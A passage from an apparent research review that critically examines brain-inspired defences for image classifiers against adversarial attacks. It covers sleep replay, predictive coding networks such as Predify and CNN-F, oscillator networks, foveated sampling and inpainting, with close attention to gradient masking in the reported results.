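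In these first experiments, sleep helped networks recover tasks they had forgotten while learning new ones, and made them better at classifying noisy pictures. Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues then tested adversarial examples in *Biologically inspired sleep algorithm for increased generalization and adversarial robustness*, using MNIST, the CUB-200 bird photographs and an artificial set of simple patterns. They used FGSM, two other gradient-based attacks and the Boundary Attack, which needs only the network's answers. On MNIST and the artificial patterns, the attacks generally had to change a picture more to fool the network after sleep than before. The improvement was inconsistent on the bird photographs, the most realistic of the three sets.

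The four attacks did not include PGD, and a defence can easily defeat the one-step FGSM by accident. The Boundary Attack is a useful addition because gradient masking cannot stop it. Defensive distillation, one of the two rival defences, trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. It was a weak comparison because Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had already defeated it in 2016. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) reviewed several brain-inspired defences, including sleep replay, and concluded that those already tested were only marginally more robust than standard networks.

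In a related experiment, described in *Sleeping Networks*, Tadros (2022) trained a fully spiking network to recognise digits and then gave it random input during simulated sleep. Afterwards it classified noisy and blurred digits better. Sleep had changed both the connections between units and their thresholds, the levels of input at which they fire, so Tadros tested the two changes separately. The new thresholds alone gave almost the full improvement, while the new connections alone gave no significant improvement. Units that had learned only a noisy pattern had mostly become harder to activate. When Tadros held the thresholds fixed during sleep and reduced the inhibition between units, changes to the connections produced the same benefit, again largely by weakening units of little use for the task. The improvement in this network could therefore come from making unhelpful units less active,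 and may not require the replay of particular memories. Tadros tested the network on random noise and blur, so it is unclear whether the same change explains why attackers needed larger perturbations after sleep.

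## Predictive coding and layer-by-layer reconstruction

Signals in the visual cortex travel down the hierarchy as well as up it. According to *Mathematical Derivation of Wave Propagation Properties in Hierarchical Neural Networks*, about as many fibres carry feedback as feedforward signals, yet the function of the feedback remains unknown. A leading explanation, predictive coding, is that each brain area predicts the activity of the area below it and uses the error to correct itself. If the theory is right, higher areas should fail to predict an attacker's perturbation, and repeated correction might remove it before it changes the label.

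Classifiers built on this idea often handle random noise a little better. The evidence that they resist attacks is weaker, and in one experiment the error correction made a network slightly easier to fool.

### Rao and Ballard's theory

Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard gave the theory its best-known form in 1999. In their model, a layer of units with activities r predicts the picture I through feedback weights U, and a higher layer predicts r in turn. Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, set out the model's equations in order to build on them. Without the non-linear steps and a few smaller terms, the total error is

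E = a · ‖I − Ur‖² + b · ‖r − r_td‖²

where r_td is the higher layer's prediction of r, and a and b set the importance of the two errors. The brain is supposed to reduce E slowly, by adjusting its connections over many pictures, and also quickly, by changing its activity while it processes a single picture. Leaving out a constant factor, the quick change is

dr/dt = a · Uᵀ(I − Ur) + b · (r_td − r)

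The term with a changes r so that r predicts the picture better. The term with b pulls r towards the higher layer's prediction. The activity settles when the two terms balance.

### Evidence from the brain

Some neurons in V1 respond strongly to a short bar but weakly to a longer one that extends beyond the part of the picture they normally respond to. Rao and Ballard found that the error units in their model behaved the same way. They had trained the model on pieces of natural photographs, in which edges usually continue, so the higher layer predicted a long bar well, which left little error, but predicted a short one badly. The effect disappeared when they switched off the higher layer's feedback.

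Other findings fit the theory. In 2002 Scott Murray and colleagues scanned people's brains and found that V1 became less active when lines formed a coherent shape, while a later area that responds to shapes became more active. In 2012 Georg Keller and colleagues let mice run through a virtual corridor and briefly froze the scene. Some V1 neurons responded strongly to the mismatch between the running and the view. *Predictive Feedback Can Account for Biphasic Responses in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus* applies the theory to the relay station in the thalamus, where a cell may respond to a bright spot at first and to a dark one a moment later. In its model, this reversal happens because the cortex subtracts a prediction from the cells' activity, so the reversal should weaken if feedback from the cortex stops.

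Most of these findings have other possible explanations. For example, inhibition between neighbouring V1 neurons can also weaken the response to a long bar. The theory also requires some signals in the brain to represent errors explicitly, and *Learning cortical hierarchies with temporal Hebbian updates* argues that this requirement makes it hard to derive valid, testable predictions. The paper's model gives neurons target activities instead of errors, yet it reproduces two effects that people often credit to predictive coding: feedback that declines with learning and responses that come earlier.

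A more direct test separates surprise from change. If an animal has learned that three identical pictures always come before a different one, a fourth identical picture is surprising even though nothing has changed. In 2024 Jacob Westerberg and colleagues reported that such surprises had little effect on neurons in most visual areas of mice and monkeys, but more effect in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Pictures that differed from the ones before them produced strong early responses. This suggests that much of what looks like prediction error in early visual areas may be a response to change.

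Predictive coding therefore remains a serious but disputed account of visual cortex.

### The four terms of Predify

Predify is a software package that adds predictive coding to an existing classifier. Choksi and colleagues applied it to VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, two convolutional networks already trained on ImageNet. They divided VGG16 into five stages and EfficientNetB0 into eight. An ordinary forward pass sets the activity eₙ of each stage n, and the stages then update their activities repeatedly:

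eₙ(t+1) = βₙ · Wᶠeₙ₋₁(t+1) + λₙ · dₙ(t) + (1 − βₙ − λₙ) · eₙ(t) − αₙ · ∇εₙ₋₁(t)

Here e₀ is the picture, which stays fixed, Wᶠ stands for the forward weights, and dₙ is the prediction of stage n that the stage above makes through its feedback weights. Each term has a separate role:

- The feedforward drive, with weight β, is what an ordinary network would compute from the stage below.
- The feedback, with weight λ, pulls the stage towards the prediction from above.
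- The memory term keeps part of the stage's current activity.
- The error correction, with weight α, changes the stage so that it predicts the stage below better. The error εₙ₋₁ is the mean squared difference between the activity of the stage below and that prediction.

The standard settings were β = 0.8, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.01. Choksi and colleagues froze the forward weights and trained only the feedback weights, to minimise

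L = Σₙ ‖eₙ − dₙ‖²

on clean photographs after a single forward pass. This training used no labels and no noisy or adversarial pictures. Before the first update, the new network gives exactly the same answers as the original, so any later difference comes from the updates.

Rao and Ballard's model has no feedforward drive, and only errors travel upwards. Choksi and colleagues found that adding the drive made training more stable. Setting β to zero removes it and restores the original theory. They also note that critics often fault predictive coding for failing to explain why feedforward activity in the brain is so much stronger than error signals.

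Predify's error correction is also "biologically implausible", as Choksi and colleagues concede, because the software computes the gradient ∇ε directly. They add that this is mathematically equivalent to sending the errors up through the feedback weights in reverse, as earlier models do. But the earlier method requires the upward connections to mirror the downward ones exactly, and it is unclear how this could happen in real neurons.

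### One step with a single unit

Take a single unit with an input of 1, a forward weight of 1 and a feedback weight of 0.5, and set β to 0.8, λ to 0 and α to 0.01. After the forward pass its activity is 1. It predicts an input of 0.5, so the squared error is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. The gradient of this error with respect to the activity is −2 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.5, and the update gives

e = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.01 × (−0.5) = 1.005

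The unit now predicts 0.5025, and the squared error falls to about 0.2475.

The feedforward drive contributes 0.8 to the new activity and the error correction only 0.005, or 160 times less. More steps hardly help, because the feedforward drive keeps pulling the activity back towards 1. The unit settles at about 1.006, although an activity of 2 would remove the error completely. With β at zero, the activity would eventually reach 2, but after 15 steps it would still be only 1.07. (The ratio in a real network may be different. The error there is an average over many values, which shrinks its gradient, and Predify scales the gradient up again to compensate.)

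Suppose an attacker raises the input from 1 to 1.1. Every number in the calculation grows by a tenth, so the unit settles at 1.107 instead of 1.006, a gap slightly larger than the attacker's change. Error correction makes the activity match the input more closely, including the perturbation. It can clean a picture only if the feedback weights cannot reproduce the perturbation because they have learned only what clean pictures look like. Otherwise, the cleaning has to come from the term with λ.

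### Results on noisy pictures

Choksi and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to the ImageNet validation pictures and measured accuracy before the first update and after 15 updates.

| Noise (standard deviation) | VGG16: before | VGG16: after | EfficientNetB0: before | EfficientNetB0: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.63% | 71.47% | 77.29% | 75.35% |
| 0.50 | 35.61% | 38.59% | 57.66% | 56.24% |
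| 0.75 | 16.69% | 18.46% | 37.11% | 41.05% |
| 1.00 | 5.59% | 7.05% | 17.03% | 23.59% |

VGG16 gained between 1.5 and 3 percentage points on noisy pictures and lost almost nothing on clean ones. EfficientNetB0 gained up to 6.6 points under heavy noise, but it lost 1.4 points at the lowest noise level and 1.9 on clean pictures.

On ImageNet-C, a test set with 19 kinds of damage such as blur, fog and noise, the standard settings helped against several kinds of noise but did not improve the average score. The average improved only after Choksi and colleagues tuned the settings on pictures with Gaussian noise.

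Members of the same group studied this tuning in *On the role of feedback in visual processing* (Alamia, Choksi and colleagues, 2021). They kept the connection weights fixed and optimised the strength of each term separately for every type and level of noise. The optimised feedback strength rose with the noise and was greatest in the early stages. With separate settings for each stage, EfficientNetB0 gained more than 20 points under the heaviest Gaussian noise, and a version of ResNet18 gained about 6 points on average at the highest noise level. When all the stages of ResNet18 shared one setting, the gain was marginal. The larger gains require the designer to know what kind of noise to expect, which an attacker will not reveal.

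Other predictive coding models have similar effects on noise. *Sparse deep predictive coding captures contour integration capabilities* describes a two-layer model of V1 and V2 in which feedback removed noise, although the model was not trained to do so. *Predictive coding explains asymmetric connectivity in the brain* reports that 15 steps of predictive feedback helped a network find places to grasp an object in noisy pictures but made it slightly worse on clean ones. The paper calls the noisy pictures adversarial, but the noise was random.

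*Reconstruction-guided attention improves the robustness and shape processing of neural networks* (Ahn, Adeli and Zelinsky, 2022) describes a network that reconstructs the object it predicts and uses the reconstruction as feedback to direct attention to parts of the picture. On handwritten digits with 15 kinds of damage, it did better on average than ordinary networks and even adversarially trained ones. It also sometimes "hallucinated" a pattern that was not there. This may resemble human error, but it also suggests that an attacker could add faint marks that lead the network to reconstruct the wrong digit.

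A weak comparison can also make feedback look more useful than it is. Choksi and colleagues re-examined a predictive coding network that Haiguang Wen and colleagues published in 2018. The feedforward baseline classified about 60% of small colour pictures correctly, and the predictive network over 70%. Small changes to the training schedule raised the baseline to 70%, and adding a standard normalisation step raised it to 72% on average, about level with the predictive network. The reconstruction errors in Wen's network also grew from one update to the next, although predictive coding should reduce them.

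### Projection towards the learned manifold

Nearly all possible arrangements of pixels look like static. Realistic photographs make up a small, connected part of the space of all pictures. Researchers call this part the data manifold. Noise usually pushes a picture off the manifold. Choksi and colleagues interpret Predify's updates as a projection that moves the network's activities back towards the manifold, which the feedback weights learned from clean photographs.

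They have some evidence for this. With each update, the activity produced by a noisy picture became more like that produced by the clean version, at every stage of both networks. The reconstructions also came slightly closer to the clean pictures. At a noise level of 1, the mean squared distance fell by about 6% for VGG16 (from 0.898 to 0.842) and by less than 1% for EfficientNetB0 (from 0.486 to 0.482).

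Even a much stronger projection would not remove every adversarial perturbation. In a toy example, two numbers, u and v, describe each picture, and realistic pictures have v = 0. A classifier gives the right answer when u + 3v is positive, and the clean picture has u = 1 and v = 0. Because the classifier is sensitive to v, an ℓ2 change of 0.32 is enough to fool it.

Adding three updates, each of which halves v and leaves u unchanged, makes the classifier's score u + 0.375v. An attacker who ignores the updates and keeps changing the input in the old direction now needs a change of 1.49, so the defence seems to have made the classifier almost five times as robust. An attacker who computes the gradient through all three updates changes mostly u, which now affects the score more than v does, and needs a change of only 0.94.

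The projection helps in this example, but testing it with the attack that ignores it overstates the benefit by more than half. Further updates could never raise the required change above 1, because an attacker can make a change of that size along the manifold, which leaves the projection nothing to correct. For photographs, the nearest point along the manifold that is classified wrongly may be well within the usual perturbation budget. The digit purifier that Athalye and colleagues broke had this weakness.

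To compute the gradient through all the updates, an attacker unrolls them, treating them as extra layers of one deep network. Each update increases the memory needed, and the added depth can mask gradients, so the attack may fail for technical reasons. If the activities have settled, the attacker can instead work out mathematically how the settled state shifts when the picture changes.

### Predify under attack

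For the attack tests, Choksi and colleagues chose 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the network classified correctly at every timestep. Each attack targeted one wrong class, which stayed the same for all timesteps. They used the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without a random start, under ℓ∞ budgets, and PGD with a random start under ℓ2 budgets. They also tested EfficientNetB0 on 100 pictures with HopSkipJump, which relies only on the network's output labels.

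On average, the attacks succeeded less often after more updates, with a few reversals. Choksi and colleagues describe the improvement as attacks needing slightly larger perturbations to succeed. They plotted the success rates at perturbation budgets near the steepest part of each curve, where a small shift in the curve changes the success rate most. They acknowledge that the networks remain far behind the best defences, partly because they did not use adversarial training.

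Using only pictures that are classified correctly at every timestep makes the timesteps easier to compare, but it excludes pictures that the updates cause the network to misclassify. The success rates are therefore not the same as robust accuracy over a whole test set. The HopSkipJump result is valuable because that attack doesn't depend on gradients passing correctly through every update, though 100 pictures is a small sample.

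Alamia and colleagues ran a more informative experiment on a network with three convolutional layers. They unrolled every version for ten timesteps, ran BIM and PGD with ℓ∞ limits, and recorded the median size of perturbation needed to fool it. They also changed the strength of each term by hand, which separates the parts of the theory:

- Versions with strong feedback from above needed larger perturbations than the plain feedforward network.
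- Versions with error correction but no feedback from above were about as easy to fool as the plain network.
- Adding error correction to the versions with strong feedback made them slightly easier to fool.

Alamia and colleagues suggest that the errors emphasise the perturbation, which the feedback weights were not trained to handle. The single-unit example earlier in this section shows how this can happen. The pull towards the prediction from the layer above was therefore useful, but the error correction that gives predictive coding its name did not help.

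It is also possible that the feedback helped only by blurring the lower layer's activities, since blurring weakens many small perturbations. Each layer in this network has half the resolution of the one below, so its prediction has to be enlarged and lacks fine detail when it is mixed in. Replacing the learned feedback with a plain blur would test this.

### Comparison with human brain activity

Predictive feedback may make a network more like the brain without making it robust. *Predictive Coding inspired convolutional networks can capture the neural dynamics* (Guo, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) compared Predify's version of VGG16 with electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure electrical activity through the scalp, from 34 people. The participants looked at 121 easy pictures and 121 hard ones in which the object was partly hidden, distorted or incomplete. Pictures counted as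 hard if people classified them much better than AlexNet, an older feedforward network, did.

The researchers trained a linear model to predict the EEG signals from the network's activity. Feedback improved the predictions for the first three of the five stages, and the improvement grew with the strength of the feedback and the number of updates. Predictions for the last two stages improved little or got worse. Between about 0.17 and 0.22 seconds after a picture appeared, the network's activity matched the EEG better for hard pictures than for easy ones. Earlier work had found that the brain processes the two sets differently at around the same time. From 0.2 seconds, the advantage for hard pictures grew with more updates.

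Guo, Choksi and colleagues describe the effects as moderate. The effects were clearest with λ at 0.5, five times the standard setting in the original Predify experiments. The study compared its model only with a purely feedforward network, so another kind of feedback might have worked equally well. It also used no adversarial images, and recognising a partly hidden object is a different problem from recognising an image in which every pixel is slightly altered. The results support the idea that feedback helps people recognise difficult images, but they do not show that it protects against attacks.

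### Feedback from a generative model

Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, took a broader idea from the same tradition. On the Bayesian brain hypothesis, the brain combines what it senses with an internal model of how the world produces sensations. Their system, a convolutional network with feedback (CNN-F), looks for an interpretation in which the label, the features of the picture and a set of hidden variables all agree. It works as follows:

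1. An ordinary forward pass produces a tentative label. The hidden variables record which units were active and which position won in each pooling step.
2. A generative model starts from the scores for the labels, runs the network's weights in reverse and produces the features that it would expect.
3. The network moves its current features h a fraction η of the way towards the generated features g, so that h becomes h + η(g − h). It adjusts the later layers in a similar way.
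4. It runs forward again. This time the sign of the feedback to each unit determines how the unit responds. A unit with a value of −2 normally outputs 0, but outputs 2 if its feedback is negative.

Unlike Predify, CNN-F trains the whole network with these loops in place. After every loop, the loss penalises both wrong labels and poor reconstructions.

On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, CNN-F was more robust than an ordinary network to FGSM and to PGD with 40 steps, without training on adversarial examples. For colour pictures, Huang and colleagues combined CNN-F with adversarial training. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. "First pass" means that the attacker targets the network's output before any feedback, and "end to end" means that the attack goes through all the loops. SPSA estimates gradients from the network's outputs after small random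 changes to the picture. In the transfer attack, the adversarial examples came from the ordinary network.

| Model | Clean | PGD, first pass | PGD, end to end | SPSA, first pass | SPSA, end to end | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 79.1% | 42.3% | 42.3% | 66.6% | 66.6% | – |
| CNN-F, last loop's answer | 78.7% | 48.9% | 49.4% | 68.8% | 51.5% | 66.2% |
| CNN-F, average over loops | 80.3% | 48.7% | 55.0% | 71.6% | 58.8% | 67.1% |

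Huang and colleagues compare the lowest figure in each row, which gives CNN-F a lead of about 6.5 points. But an end-to-end attack, which goes through the loops, uses more information about the system's final answer than a first-pass attack, which ignores them, so it should lower accuracy at least as much. With PGD, it lowered accuracy less. In a version that generated features closer to the input image and averaged its answers over the loops, accuracy was 45.6% under the first-pass attack and 67.4% under the end-to-end one.

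Huang and colleagues give two reasons in their appendix. Some of the operations have no usable gradient, so the attack had to approximate one, and the unrolled network is several times deeper than the original. Athalye and colleagues identified both as causes of gradient masking.

The SPSA results also cast doubt on CNN-F's 6.5-point lead. SPSA, which has to estimate gradients from outputs, was 24 points weaker than PGD against the ordinary network, but only 2 points weaker against CNN-F's last answer when attacking end to end. This suggests that PGD's gradients through the loops were poor. If accurate gradients gave PGD the same 24-point advantage on CNN-F, accuracy would be about 27%, well below the ordinary network's 42.3%. That advantage might not carry over, but under end-to-end SPSA, CNN-F's last answer was already 15 points less accurate than the ordinary network.

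The feedback could do little to repair the features. With the step size η of 0.1 and the two loops that Huang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the original, attacked features still make up 81% (0.9 × 0.9) of the mixture. CNN-F was also trained differently, on clean pictures as well as adversarial ones, and with an extra loss that pushed the generated features of an attacked picture towards those of the clean one. Some of the benefit may come from that training and not from feedback at test time.

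### A predictive coding network as a filter

A predictive coding network can also work as a purifier in front of an unchanged classifier. *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding* (Ganjidoost and Orchard, 2024) uses one in which every unit has a value and a separate error node. The upward and downward connections have separate weights that learn from local activity and do not have to mirror each other, which makes the network more biologically plausible than Predify.

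The filter first holds its input fixed at the attacked picture while the rest of the network settles. It then lets the input change too, and the whole network, including the picture, moves towards lower total prediction error. The classifier receives the changed picture.

Ganjidoost and Orchard made the adversarial examples by attacking the classifiers alone. They used FGSM, BIM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner method, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. The table gives the share of attacked pictures that the classifier got wrong before and after filtering, so lower is better. The last two columns are averages over FGSM, BIM and PGD.

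| Data and classifier | Carlini–Wagner: before | Carlini–Wagner: after | Others: before | Others: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 79.9% | 15.4% | 29.9% | 12.3% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 74.0% | 11.6% | 22.4% | 16.5% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 73.0% | 38.0% | 80.1% | 61.7% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 100.0% | 17.5% | 76.1% | 53.2% |

The abstract claims improvements in robustness of about 82% and 65% on the two data sets. These figures match the average share of successful Carlini–Wagner examples that the filter repaired. They cover only pictures that the predictive coding network classified correctly before the attack. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy was 22.6%, so the figure excludes more than three quarters of the pictures. On MNIST pictures that the network misclassified, filtering repaired 44% and 57% of the successful examples for the two classifiers.

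The Carlini–Wagner method usually stops just beyond the boundary between two labels, so almost any slight change to the picture may move it back across. Ganjidoost and Orchard found that a Gaussian blur also repaired some of the examples, though the predictive coding network did better on average. They describe their method as ineffective against FGSM, BIM and PGD, and leave the explanation to future work. One likely reason is that these attacks use their whole perturbation budget and go further past the boundary. The paper gives this budget as 0.75, without a unit. That probably means 0.75% of the brightness range, or about 2/255, because 75% of the range would let an attacker erase any digit.

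Ganjidoost and Orchard describe how an attack on the filter and the classifier together could succeed. The filter moves each picture towards the nearest low-error state. If a perturbation pushes the picture closer to a wrong one, the filter moves it further from the right answer. They observed such failures even though none of their attacks was designed to cause them. An attacker could use BPDA to produce more.

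### Predictive coding as a training method

Much recent work uses predictive coding to train a network, which doesn't necessarily change how the trained network processes an image. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) explains why, for networks whose predictions run from the image towards the label. During training, the output is fixed to the correct label, which creates prediction errors to reduce. At test time the output is not fixed, so every layer can take exactly the value that the layer below predicts. All the errors are then zero, and one ordinary forward pass gives the same answer. Such training might still produce more robust weights, but the network has no corrective feedback at test time to remove a perturbation.

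*Bidirectional predictive coding* (2025) keeps predictions in both directions at test time. In one test, between 10% and 90% of the pixels are missing, and the network fills them in as it classifies the picture. This is pattern completion, not defence against an attacker. It is also slow, taking 600,000 update steps to make sure the network settles.

The most striking recent results come from a different kind of prediction. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) first train a network to predict the features of one altered view of a picture from those of another, such as two different crops. Their method, X-PhiNet, is inspired by a theory that the hippocampus learns by predicting signals across short delays. X-PhiNet does not use the layer-by-layer reconstruction that Rao and Ballard proposed.

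The network replaces ordinary units with artificial oscillators. Each is an arrow of fixed length that turns in response to the picture and to neighbouring arrows, a little as pendulum clocks on the same wall fall into step. Habibi and colleagues hoped that neighbours would pull an oscillator back if a perturbation disturbed it. They trained the network without adversarial examples. Because the oscillators start in random positions, the CIFAR-10 results in the table are for the version of AutoAttack designed for randomised defences.

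| Model | Clean | Robust at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 82.17% | 0.31% |
| ResNet-50 with predictive pretraining | 82.04% | 0.17% |
| Oscillators alone | 84.99% | 64.98% |
| Oscillators with predictive pretraining | 86.81% | 76.63% |

Predictive pretraining did not protect an ordinary network, so the oscillators account for most of the reported robustness. The extra gain from pretraining does not seem to depend on the link with the hippocampus. In preliminary tests, SimSiam, a standard pretraining method without that biological motivation, did almost as well as X-PhiNet.

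The figure of 76.63% is too high. When Habibi and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 with PGD and passed the resulting images to their full system, the full system's accuracy fell to 70.59%. This black-box attack therefore did more damage than the white-box one, which is a standard sign of gradient masking. They acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce the accuracy further. As evidence against masking, they cite the gradient-free Square Attack, which left accuracy at 81.81%, but that result does not explain why the transferred images worked better than the white-box attack. For the oscillators alone, the transfer attack was weaker than AutoAttack, as expected. When the systems are compared by their lowest accuracy under any of these attacks, the benefit of pretraining shrinks from 11.7 points to 5.6.

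The robustness also depends on the number of dimensions. The oscillators in the table are two-dimensional arrows. With four-dimensional arrows, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues conjecture that arrows on a circle are too tightly coupled to follow an attacker's changes independently, while four dimensions leave room for a perturbation to get past. The two-dimensional version may instead only hide its gradients better. Adversarial examples made on the four-dimensional version, where the attack clearly works, would be a good test of the two-dimensional one because the networks are otherwise so similar.

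## Eye movements, retinal sampling and filling-in

A classifier receives a grid of pixels that is equally sharp everywhere, and an attacker chooses a small change for each pixel. The eye, by contrast, registers fine detail only near the centre of gaze and moves several times a second, and the brain fills in regions from which it gets no signal. Researchers have used each of these facts to design defences that alter a picture before classification. Most of these defences help only against very small perturbations, or against attacks that ignore part of the defence. The one with the boldest claims lost most of its robustness when other researchers designed an attack for it.

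### A sharp centre, moving eyes and a blind spot

Cones, the cells that provide sharp colour vision, are packed most densely in the fovea, a small pit in the retina. According to *Vision encoders should be image size agnostic and task driven* (2025), people see most sharply within a circle of 1–2 degrees around the direction of gaze, about the width of a thumb at arm's length. Outside this circle, resolution drops quickly and colour vision weakens. In *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, Shah and Raj (2023) state that people see less than 1% of the visual field in high fidelity.

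People gather detail from the rest of a scene by moving their eyes. Large jumps, called saccades, move the fovea to a new place about three times a second. Between saccades, the eyes make smaller involuntary jumps called microsaccades. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) give their size in *Ensemble everything everywhere* as roughly 2 to 100 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). The fovea can resolve about 1 arcminute, so even the smallest microsaccade shifts the image by at least one "pixel". The usual explanation for microsaccades is that a perfectly still image would fade from view.

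Each eye also has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, which has no light-sensitive cells there. People who close one eye don't see a hole, because the brain fills the gap to match the surroundings. In 1995 Peter De Weerd and colleagues studied a similar effect in monkeys, using a textured pattern with a blank square. People who stare near such a square see the texture spread into it after several seconds. Over a similar time, neurons in the monkeys' V2 and a neighbouring area that responded to the square's location became more active, as if the texture were really there. Filling-in can also mislead people. In 2017 Benedikt Ehinger and colleagues asked people which of two striped patches was unbroken, and they tended to choose the one partly in their blind spot, although they could not see all of it.

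Eye movements are probably not the main reason people resist ordinary adversarial examples. A saccade takes about 200 milliseconds to start. In the 2023 experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, each picture appeared for only 200 milliseconds, so viewers had almost no time to move their eyes. Perturbations from an ordinary network still had very little effect on their answers.

### Sampling a picture as the retina does

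Reddy, Pant and colleagues built two kinds of network for *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020). The retinal version samples the image more densely around a chosen fixation point than further away. The output has the same number of pixels as the input, so the centre looks magnified and the edges squeezed. The cortical version copies a property of V1, where cells that respond to the same place differ in how large an area they cover. It cuts out four squares around the fixation point, 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels wide, resizes them all to 40 by 40, and processes each in a separate branch.

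Both versions use a random fixation point for each training picture. At test time they use five fixed points, at the centre and towards the four corners, and average the resulting logits. Reddy and colleagues also tested a network that averages over five ordinary crops, to check whether any benefit came simply from sampling several parts of a picture.

On clean ImageNet pictures, the retinal version was the most accurate at 62.9%, compared with 61.3% for the five crops, 59.5% for a standard network and 56.3% for the cortical version. Under attack with ℓ∞ budgets up to 0.02 (about 5/255), the two brain-inspired versions beat the better of the other two networks by 0 to about 30 percentage points. At larger budgets they made no significant difference. On a set of ten visually distinct classes, such as pandas and snakes, PGD reduced the retinal version's accuracy to 60.0% at a budget of 0.01,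 23.6% at 0.02 and 1.4% at 0.05. These figures are generous, because the attack counted as a success only if it pushed the right label out of the top three.

The ablations are the most useful part of the work. Reddy and colleagues discarded pixels evenly across the image and enlarged the result, which made the network less robust than the better baseline. They concluded that the retinal version's gain came from sampling unevenly. They suggested that uneven sampling trains the network to rely on larger features, but did not test this directly.

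For the cortical version, splitting a network into branches did not help when every branch received the same kind of input. Blurring the crops helped a little. Using only the largest square, shrunk to 40 by 40 pixels, helped more, but not as much as using all four sizes. Some of the gain therefore came from losing fine detail and some from combining several scales. Applying retinal sampling before cutting out the four squares was no better than either method alone.

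Reddy and colleagues also checked carefully for gradient masking. They propagated gradients through the sampling, and because the fixation points were fixed, they didn't need to average over random draws. PGD reduced accuracy at least as much as FGSM, and attacks on the complete system were much stronger than transfer attacks. At a budget of 0.005, PGD left the retinal version with 56% accuracy on pictures it had classified correctly, while examples made on a standard network left it with 93%. BPDA was less effective than the true gradient. The Boundary Attack found larger perturbations than PGD did, but they ran that comparison on only one picture, of a panda.

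These checks make complete masking unlikely, but most of the attacks took only five steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack left even the standard network with 69% accuracy, so it was too weak to be an informative test. On CIFAR-10 the retinal and cortical versions were less robust than an adversarially trained network, and their accuracy was close to zero at a budget of 0.05.

Later results are less favourable. Liu, Ts'o and colleagues (2025) report in *SAFER-AiD* that a network with retinal sampling scored 0.0% on ImageNet after 25 steps of AutoAttack's version of PGD, at a small budget of 1/255. They were comparing it with their own defence, and distinguishing 1,000 classes is harder than distinguishing ten. Even so, retinal sampling does not seem to protect well on realistic data.

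Shah and Raj imitated the loss of sharpness with a different method, a filter called R-Blur. It adds random noise to the picture, then blurs it and reduces its colour more strongly with distance from the fixation point. At test time, a model trained to predict where people look chooses five fixation points. Shah and Raj found that networks with R-Blur were 12 to 25 percentage points more accurate on altered pictures than the same networks without it. The R-Blur networks were also more accurate than a network that averaged over five randomly rotated, shifted and sheared copies of the picture, so averaging over several views did not explain the whole gain. Blurring and loss of colour both contributed. Adversarial training still gave better protection against attacks, although R-Blur was more accurate on pictures with severe non-adversarial damage. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, R-Blur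 kept 18.0% accuracy at 1/255, 2.7% at 2/255 and none at 4/255.

### Deleting part of a picture and predicting it back

The way the brain fills in the blind spot suggests a different kind of defence. If a system discards part of an altered picture and predicts it from the rest, the prediction might not contain the attacker's changes. Vargas, Liao and Kanzaki tried this in two ways in *Perceptual Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Their systems work directly from what is left of the picture, whereas CARSO rebuilds a picture from a classifier's activations.

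The inpainting version makes ten copies of the picture and hides a different 10% of each. An autoencoder predicts each hidden part from the visible 90%. The system then joins the ten predicted parts into a complete picture, which contains no original pixels, and passes it to the classifier. The other version adds noise to the picture, uses a generative network to enlarge it and remove the noise, and then shrinks it to its original size.

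Inpainting removes only changes that can't be predicted from the surrounding pixels. Suppose the autoencoder predicts each hidden pixel as the average of its eight neighbours. If the attacker alternately brightens and darkens pixels by 8/255 in a chequerboard pattern, four neighbours are brighter and four are darker, so the changes cancel. But if the attacker brightens a whole patch by 8/255, the average rises by 8/255 and the full change remains. An attacker who knows about the defence can therefore switch to smoother perturbations. The brain does not face this problem at the blind spot, because it has no signal there to replace and nobody has tampered with the surroundings.

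The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10. Vargas and colleagues tested each attack on 500 randomly chosen images, with a budget of 8/255 for FGSM and PGD. The ten-pixel attack uses no gradients. "FGSM-trained" means that training included adversarial examples made with FGSM.

| System | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Ten pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 93.0% | 17.7% | 0.0% | 18.2% |
| Ordinary network, FGSM-trained | 89.2% | 25.2% | 0.0% | 17.8% |
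| Ordinary network, pruned | 85.8% | 63.8% | 56.8% | 4.1% |
| Inpainting | 89.4% | 25.6% | 5.0% | 54.2% |
| Inpainting, FGSM-trained | 88.5% | 88.3% | 82.5% | 50.4% |
| Noise and enlargement | 83.8% | 63.4% | 69.3% | 73.9% |
| Noise and enlargement, FGSM-trained | 82.7% | 75.3% | 75.5% | 73.9% |

Inpainting alone gave almost no protection against PGD. It helped much more against the ten-pixel attack, as one would expect, since a few isolated altered pixels are easy to replace from their surroundings. Hiding larger blocks raised accuracy under PGD from 5.0% to 53.7% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.4% to 73.5%.

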